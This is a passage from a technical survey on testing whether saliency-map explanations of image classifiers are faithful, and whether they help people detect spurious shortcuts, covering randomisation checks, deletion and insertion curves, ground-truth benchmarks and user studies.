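A disagreement between methods with different settings can reflect the model, although Sarpong and Commey argue that it reflects only the settings. For a weighted sum, blacking out one region at a time gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients from black, so a gap larger than numerical error shows that the model is not a weighted sum. Integrated Gradients gives the head 0.5 in both toy classifiers, but covering the head lowers the score by 1 in the classifier that needs both cues and doesn't change it in the one where either cue is enough. With only two cues, comparing these numbers shows whether the legs could replace the head.

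## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

When two explanations conflict, researchers need a way to check them against the model. Nobody has a record of a network's true reasons, so every test measures a proxy, such as whether the heatmap changes when the network's weights change, or whether the class score falls when the highlighted pixels are removed. Each test implies a different definition of faithfulness, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

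### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) start from the minimal requirement that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. Their parameter randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the heatmap at each stage with the original. They ran it on Inception v3, a convolutional network for photographs, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

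The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM changed as the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same picture even when all the weights were random. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but the signs became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random.

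The multiplication by the input accounts for this. Take four pixels with the values 0, 0, 200 and 10, and two unrelated sets of random gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradients | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| First product | 0 | 0 | 100 | −4 |
| Second gradients | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second product | 0 | 0 | −140 | 9 |

Both products highlight the third pixel because it is bright, although the gradients have nothing in common. Only the signs show that the two networks differ, and many heatmaps discard the sign. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, that multiplying by the input carries its structure into the map, whatever the model's parameters.

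Adebayo and colleagues' data randomisation test trains a network on shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but it does no better than chance on new ones. If its heatmaps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot explain the relationship between pictures and labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, and the Integrated Gradients maps still clearly showed the digit's shape.

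Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output closely resembles some heatmaps. They show how this can happen in a network with a single convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum. Across a uniform patch of the image, the same ReLU units are active around every pixel, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. Edges therefore appear in the map even when the filter is random.

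Passing these tests proves that a heatmap depends on the weights or the labels, but not that it depends on them in the right way. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or LRP, though Sixt and colleagues, studying positive-only rules, later found the same insensitivity in several versions of LRP.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, included LIME among the seven methods they tested. They randomised one layer at a time in five convolutional networks, used 900 photographs, and counted a method as sensitive if the average structural similarity between the old and new heatmaps was no higher than 0.99. All seven methods passed, including guided backpropagation, but the threshold is very lenient, since two maps with a similarity of 0.98 would look nearly identical. LIME's high score is also hard to interpret because its explanations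 can vary between runs even when the network stays the same.

Sriram and Conati, citing Sixt and colleagues, add that the 2018 study used flawed code for guided backpropagation, so its claim that the method's maps did not change at all may be too strong. But guided backpropagation still had low sensitivity on three of Sriram and Conati's five networks, so the flawed code does not fully explain the method's weakness.

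### The case against the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test favours methods that do badly on a different test. On three convolutional networks and 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this measure, but ranked below them on the randomisation test.

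One reason is that the test rewards noise. Structural similarity includes the factor

(2σ(AB) + C) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C)

where σ(AB) is the covariance of two maps A and B within a patch, σ(A)² and σ(B)² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For identical maps the factor is 1. For two maps of unrelated random noise the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero too. A program that ignores the network and paints random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which may be part of why they do so well.

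Another reason is that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay the same when upper layers are randomised. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, its upper layers cannot use the lake, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map must leave it dark in both cases. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of ResNet-34, in which skip connections carry signals around each layer. The scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomisation were strongly correlated, so the network's behaviour had changed less than the test assumes.

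Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are random. Binder and colleagues considered two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least ten times as high as the other. They proved that if random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore remain prominent in the heatmap.

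These arguments are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they apply best when part of the network is still intact. They are a much weaker defence of a map that looks the same after every layer has been randomised. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check of whether randomisation has any effect. Several of them helped to invent LRP, which benefits from the argument, but this does not affect the mathematics.

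### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over several noisy samples to reduce the influence of noise in the maps. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, instead of using a similarity measure. It measures complexity by entropy, which is high when values are spread out irregularly. According to *REPEAT* (2024), the idea is that a trained network's explanation should be focused, while a random network's should be close to random.

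Passing Efficient MPRT shows only that training made the maps more orderly, so a heatmap concentrated on the wrong object would also pass. The repaired versions of the test also do not suit every method. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and both repaired versions to Grad-CAM on three convolutional networks. The values were zero or very small on all three, however accurate the network was, and the paper concludes that these measures are unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

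The choice of similarity measure can change whether a method passes a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fully randomised a vision transformer and compared the maps from before and after. For gradient-weighted attention rollout, the cosine similarity was 1.000, which suggests that the method fails completely, but the rank correlation was −0.130, which suggests that it passes. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps, even if they rank the patches differently. Only Integrated Gradients appeared clearly sensitive to the randomisation on all four measures.

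A method can also be modified to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes gradient times input and LRP so that the classes compete for each pixel, and both then pass. It suggests that randomising a whole layer is crude and calls for subtler checks. One subtler option, used in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), is to leave the network unchanged and measure the structural similarity between the heatmap for the labelled class and the heatmap for another class. This test is more relevant to an engineer whose classifier has confused a pedestrian with a cyclist.

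### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests leave the network as it is and alter the picture. The deletion and insertion tests, which Telnoff and colleagues ran on scanned documents, remove or restore the highest-ranked parts first. Schinagl and colleagues define each score as the average probability P of the class over all N steps:

deletion = (1/N) Σ P(image with the top k pixels replaced)

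insertion = (1/N) Σ P(blank image with the top k pixels restored)

An explanation counts as faithful if it has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores depend only on how the explanation ranks the pixels, so they cannot show whether the sizes of the attributions are right.

The two toy pedestrian classifiers show why researchers report both. Each takes an image with three regions (head, legs and road) and outputs 0 or 1. One classifier outputs 1 if either the head or the legs are present. Deleting the head leaves its output at 1, then deleting the legs lowers it to 0, and deleting the road keeps it there. The deletion score for this order is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. The table gives the scores for three orders.

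| Order of regions | Both needed: deletion | Both needed: insertion | Either suffices: deletion | Either suffices: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, legs, road | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Head, road, legs | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Road, head, legs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A wrong ranking can still score well on one of the two curves. The second order wrongly ranks the road above the legs, but the deletion test misses this error if the classifier needs both the head and the legs, because removing the head already brings the output to 0. The insertion test misses it if either cue is enough, because the head alone brings the output to 1.

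Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* that the insertion curve tended to give broader maps higher scores and ranked the methods differently from the deletion curve. They advise against ranking methods by insertion alone.

### The problem of damaged images

A photograph with a thousand black pixels scattered across it is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability falls, the pixels may have been important, or the damage may have caused the drop by making the image unfamiliar. LIME's altered copies cause the same problem. A removal test that uses the same fill as LIME may also favour LIME, because the explanation and the test share the same error.

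*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the September 2026 study of breast MRI, measured how much the choice of replacement matters. It tested a vision transformer on 116 scans, which the model sorted into no lesion, benign and malignant. The study compared four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced it with a fixed value, either an extreme black, an extreme white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, needs no replacement value because it stops the transformer from using the patch at all. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better, and the scores for removing patches in a random order.

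| Order of patches | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the explanations were hardly better than chance, and HiResCAM was slightly worse, but with attention masking they all clearly beat the random order. An engineer who tested only with black patches might have rejected every method, even though the damage from the patches was probably hiding the differences. HiResCAM multiplies activations and gradients position by position to keep the information that Grad-CAM loses by averaging, but it scored worse than Grad-CAM with every replacement.

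The choice of class also changed the ranking. Attention rollout does not depend on the class, so to compare it with Grad-CAM on equal terms, the study averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout at 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to come from being given the class to explain.

Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied on deletion. Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion, 0.637 to 0.621, while gradient attention rollout was ahead over the first 30% of deletions. These gaps are small for 116 scans, and the confidence intervals overlap. According to the study, such tests also depend on granularity, the size of the pieces removed, but it was not varied. The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans, which does not invalidate a test of faithfulness, but the ranking may differ for a more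 accurate model.

### Retraining and better infill

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a new classifier on damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Researchers remove the pixels that the explanation ranks highest from the training images and train the new classifier on the result, as *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes. If the explanation found the informative pixels, this classifier should be much less accurate than one trained on images with random pixels removed. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal.

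Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the new classifier is not the one that needs explaining. Suppose a classifier recognises pedestrians only by their heads, and a faithful explanation marks the heads. If the heads are removed, the new classifier can learn to recognise legs and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count the explanation as a failure. It measures whether the marked pixels hold information that no other pixels hold, which is useful for understanding a dataset but less useful for understanding a particular network.

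ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the original classifier and improves the fill by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In ROAR, the outline of the removed area can reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole still looks like a bird. ROAD's fill blends into the surroundings, which makes the outline harder to see. Blending works less well for large holes, where few original neighbours remain. Attention masking avoids the choice of fill but works only for transformers.

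### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build a task in which the relevant part of the picture is known in advance. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. A network answered questions such as what material the small cyan sphere was made of. For the 39,761 simple questions, only one object mattered, and the software recorded which pixels belonged to it.

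The main measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the heatmap's total relevance that lies on the target object. If the object covers K pixels, rank accuracy counts how many of the K highest-ranked pixels lie on it. The table gives averages for questions that the network answered correctly. Large objects cover at least 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects |
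|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one expected from the randomisation test. Grad-CAM passed that test but comes last here, while guided backpropagation does fairly well despite failing it. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of its low score, since its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55 for large objects.

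These figures are best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported whichever did best on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with a baseline of the average colour but only 0.27 with a black one, the original default. SmoothGrad's originally recommended settings would have lowered its score by at least 0.10. The best version of LRP used the alpha 1, beta 0 rule in the hidden layers and the special rule for pixels at the input, while using the epsilon rule in every layer did very poorly. An engineer with a real classifier has no known correct explanations to compare against, so cannot tune a method this way.

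The benchmark also assumes that the network uses the target object. This is safe for questions about colour, and restricting the test to those questions hardly changed the results. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87, and the methods ranked in much the same order. But a high score does not show that a heatmap explains why the network chose one answer over another, given what Sixt and Landgraf found when they rebuilt the experiment.

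Arras and colleagues left out LIME because they concentrated on methods that give the same map every time. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is better suited to methods that remove regions. It consists of artificial birds, and software can remove their beaks, wings and other parts one at a time. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an unusual input for the classifier. Researchers can then compare the attribution of each part with the effect of removing it. The drawback is that artificial birds are much simpler than photographs of a street.

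### Overlap with an expert's outline

A doctor's or an engineer's outline of the object is a reasonable known answer in CLEVR-XAI, because the background is uninformative by design. In real photographs, a classifier may rely on the background. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach because they relied on the grass that usually surrounds cows. A faithful heatmap for such a classifier would highlight the grass and overlap poorly with the outline of the cow, so overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Overlap can also be high for trivial reasons. Most photographers put the subject in the middle, so a program that always points to the centre does well.

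In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a human expert. The gap between Grad-CAM and the expert was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the classifier was more confident.

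*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) compared eight saliency methods with networks trained to locate abnormalities, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Abnormality | Eight heatmap methods | Network trained to locate it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024–0.224 | 0.404 |
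| Pneumonia | 0.160–0.519 | 0.596 |

These results show that a hospital should not use such heatmaps to find a collapsed lung, but not that the heatmaps misrepresent the classifiers. A low overlap may mean that the heatmap is wrong, or that the classifier relies on something outside the outline, such as a chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In the second case, the heatmap is valuable because it reveals what the classifier relies on.

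Arun and colleagues also ran a randomisation test, which does check whether an explanation reflects the model. Five of the eight methods failed it for collapsed lung but only two for pneumonia. The same method can therefore pass or fail depending on the task, a problem Binder and colleagues had noted earlier.

### A limit of principle

Some attributions do not contain the information that users want, and better tests cannot add it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear means that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it easily is for neural networks, such attributions can be no better than random guessing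 for predicting how the model responds when a feature changes.

A single pixel is enough to see why. Let its brightness x run from a baseline of 0 to 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method has to give the pixel an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 4 − 6 = −2, so darkening the pixel slightly would lower the output of f and raise that of g. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which will happen.

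Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, so the theorem covers them. It does not directly cover the other methods. The plain gradient is not complete, and neither are LIME's coefficients in general. LRP conserves the score, but rules such as z-plus are not linear. A global decision tree does not produce attributions. Methods outside the theorem can still fail. For example, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of slightly darkening a pixel, but it can be wrong about the effect of blacking it out.

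The theorem shows only that attributions can fail. They work well for a model known to be a weighted sum, for example. The theorem doesn't apply to direct experiments on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs that help answer it, such as pictures with the pedestrian's legs covered.

There is a practical limit too, since small changes to an image can alter its heatmap while the prediction stays the same.

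### How the methods rank in 2025 and 2026

Recent rankings depend heavily on the architecture. Schinagl and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests for vision transformers on 50,000 photographs and averaged the scores over black, grey and blurred replacements. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and ViT-B/32 into patches of 32 by 32. TIS removes random sets of patches and records the effect, much as LIME does with superpixels. LeGrad uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights. AHA, Schinagl and colleagues' own method, is the second network trained to output heatmaps, shown here with three refinement steps per picture.

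| Method | ViT-B/16: deletion | ViT-B/16: insertion | ViT-B/32: deletion | ViT-B/32: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.234 | 0.529 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.190 | 0.554 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.192 | 0.550 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.170 | 0.609 |
| AHA, refined | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.126 | 0.608 |

AHA's lead is expected, because its training optimises deletion and insertion directly. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are only proxies for explanation quality, but report that AHA also compares favourably on other measures, including ROAD. TIS did best among the methods not trained on the tests. It works by removing patches, as the tests do. On ViT-B/16 it took 1.2 seconds per picture, compared with 0.014 seconds for Grad-CAM.

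Grad-CAM had the worst scores on both transformers, yet it was at or near the top in the breast MRI study, which also used a vision transformer. The two studies differ in their images, number of classes, replacements and way of adapting Grad-CAM to a transformer, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. A ranking of methods on one transformer is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on another.

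Sakib and colleagues compared methods on three convolutional segmentation models. Removing regions and measuring the effect gave the best deletion results, while a gradient method was faster and more stable when the image changed slightly. For classification, Binder and colleagues' older results still support LRP over plain gradients on removal tests. However, Sixt and colleagues found that, in the same type of network, positive-only rules produce maps that don't depend on the class being explained.

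Neither Schinagl and colleagues nor the MRI study tested LIME or LRP. The best recent evidence for LRP on transformers comes from Yuan and colleagues' comparison, in which AttnLRP performed well, but they used a model that generates text answers rather than an ordinary classifier. Global decision trees are missing from these rankings because they produce no heatmap. Researchers judge them by their fidelity instead.

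## Whether explanations help people find faults

An explanation can accurately reflect a model without helping people find its faults. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people a classifier with a known defect and recording whether they notice the defect, or by asking people to predict where a classifier will make mistakes.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier by choosing 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

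They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing LIME explanations of the same pictures. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned the snow or background.

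| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions favoured LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the fault, and snow is easy to see and fills whole superpixels. Both of the classifier's errors suggested that it relied on snow, and 12 students had suspected this before they saw the explanations. No control group answered twice without explanations, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change. The students also never saw a sound classifier, and explanations might have made them distrust that one too.

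The same researchers did include a better classifier in a separate experiment, but on text. The worse classifier was more accurate on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). People who saw explanations of both side by side were good at picking the one that would do better on new pages.

### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They compared a neural network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, both recognised horses very well. The network's LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some pictures the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the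 lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested their suspicion by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's output for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". This result would hold even if LRP were unfaithful, because they used the heatmap only to decide where to look.

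Ten randomly chosen horse pictures have an 89% chance of including at least one with a tag. If a mark appears in only 1% of pictures, the chance is about 10%, so a person who looks at a few heatmaps will probably miss it. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to search whole datasets:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Group the heatmaps by spectral clustering, which links each heatmap to similar ones and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.
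3. Have a person look at examples from each group and work out what the classifier is responding to.

For the older classifier, SpRAy divided the horse pictures into four groups. In one, the heatmaps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two groups were pictures with the source tag, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones.

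SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

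The grouping can only separate faults that make heatmaps look different. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead adds up the attribution in meaningful regions of each picture and collects the totals in a table. It reports finding shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of pictures. Like LIME with superpixels, the method can miss a mark that the segmentation merges with its surroundings.

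### Hidden biases in tumour images

Medical datasets are often small, which makes accidental correlations more likely. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues trained networks to detect cancer in microscope images of tissue and used LRP to study three problems.

One fault arose because people had labelled each of 2,116 breast-tissue images according to only the cell in its centre. Heatmaps showed that a network concentrated on the centre. It sometimes missed cancer elsewhere, even though it did well on the test images, which had the same bias. Training on random crops spread the relevance more evenly and improved the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, by 5%.

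Hägele and colleagues introduced the second problem themselves by painting a 5 by 5 pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer image. In some images the square was hardly visible. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same mark, and a heatmap of a single affected image showed that the network was relying on the corner.

In the third experiment, the researchers left dead tissue out of the training images. The network then mistook large parts of it for cancer, and positive relevance appeared on half of the dead areas they examined. In this case, the heatmap located an error that a pathologist could recognise without knowing anything about the network.

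These examples show that a fine-grained heatmap can contain a clue to a bias. They are weaker evidence that people would find the clue, since the researchers already knew about the biases and did not test pathologists who were unaware of them.

### Marks that light up whether or not the model uses them

Highlighting a mark in an image is useful evidence that a model relies on the mark only if the explanation would not also highlight it for a model that ignores it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 pictures of cats, 4,800 of dogs, and a translucent watermark. They trained networks on three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures carried the watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

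Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on similar test pictures but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test picture.

Clark and colleagues then compared five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two LRP rules with the settings from the horse study. They divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent. Whether a network had learned the shortcut or been trained on balanced pictures explained only 2–3% of the variation in the ratio, while the presence of the watermark explained 61–70%. Attribution to the watermark was highest in networks trained without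 any watermarked pictures.

Multiplying by pixel values is part of the cause. Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels and low numbers for bright ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, but LRP with the epsilon rule now gave the bright watermark less attribution than the same area without the watermark.

The comparison used absolute values, which do not distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence for "cat". A network trained on balanced pictures may also respond to the watermark in a way that cancels its effect where it covers the animal, so attribution to the watermark is not necessarily an error. Even so, an engineer could not have used these heatmaps to tell which networks had the fault.

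This criticism does not undermine the horse case. If heatmaps highlighted any conspicuous mark, the neural network's heatmap should have concentrated on the tag, but it did not. The edited pictures also confirmed which classifier depended on the tag. Without those edits, the highlighted corner would be much weaker evidence of that dependence.

### Shortcuts that the reviewer does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered the case of an engineer who receives a trained model and does not know what might be wrong with it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures for one class.

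They confirmed that the networks relied on these shortcuts by adding the signal to pictures that the networks had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class associated with the signal, and as normal only if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user supplies, and influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on a prediction. They did not test LIME, LRP or extracted trees.

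The study measured the structural similarity between each heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the shortcut. A good method should score high when the network uses the shortcut and low when it does not. The table gives some of the averages. The study did not report the share of shortcuts that people detected from the heatmaps.

| Pictures and signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
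|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands with tag, network uses it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands with tag, network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs with tag, network uses it | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs with tag, network ignores it | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hands with blur, network uses it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps marked a visible tag fairly well, but they marked it almost as strongly when the network did not use it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient gave a stronger sign of a fault for the normal network than for the faulty one. For the blurred background, no method marked the area the network was using.

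An engineer who does not suspect the tag may also look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps for such pictures. On hands, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so an engineer would notice nothing unusual. It was only 0.35–0.39 for the other methods, but separately trained networks can have different heatmaps for harmless reasons. An engineer with one network also has no normal copy to compare it with. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. However, it too tests methods by comparing models with and without the shortcut. This shows that the explanations contain the information, but not that a person with a single model would recognise it.

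Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
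| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led the typical participant to reject the faulty classifier. Explanations did lower its rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, but with influence functions the normal classifier's rating fell by the same amount. The faulty classifier's median rating was below the midpoint only among people who had both a warning and TCAV.

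### Shortcuts that fill the picture or cover the object

A heatmap shows where something is, which is little help when a shortcut is everywhere. Suppose a classifier's score is simply the average brightness of the n pixels in a picture:

S = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

If a classifier's score is the mean brightness of an image's n pixels, the gradient is 1/n for every pixel, so the saliency map is a uniform grey. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give xᵢ/n, a faint copy of the photograph. For a white ambulance against a dark wall, both of these maps would highlight the ambulance, and a viewer would conclude that the classifier had recognised it. By default, LIME fills each hidden segment with its mean colour, which leaves the average brightness unchanged, so every coefficient is zero. A global decision tree could represent the rule directly if brightness were among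 its features.

Clark and colleagues built a brightness shortcut into a training set by darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on it scored 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class. To make the shortcut as easy as possible to see in the heatmaps, the researchers stored lightness as a separate channel and measured that channel's share of the attribution. For four of the five methods, the share depended on how bright the picture was, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned to use brightness. The exception was deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation.

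Such shortcuts occur in practice. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect a whole image.

A shortcut is also hard to see in a heatmap when it lies on the object itself. If most pedestrians in a training set are road workers, a classifier may learn to recognise reflective vests. The heatmap would highlight the person's torso, as it would for a classifier that recognises bodies. An engineer could test which feature the classifier relies on by running it on photographs of the same person with and without the vest.

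Sometimes the feature a network wrongly relies on is missing from the picture being explained. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to rely on a red patch in its training pictures and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not show the patch because it was not in the sheep picture. Tracing the prediction to the most influential training picture, and to its most influential pixels, revealed the problem.

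Methods that search for concepts automatically can still miss these faults. Adebayo and colleagues examined one that cuts pictures into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A global tree built on such segments would have the same weakness.

### Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME with the same task

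Few studies give different groups of people different heatmaps for the same task. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) did so with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps from a standard network. They estimated how often the network was right about that class and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

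The table shows the results next to two measures of faithfulness for the same heatmaps. Deletion should be low and insertion high.

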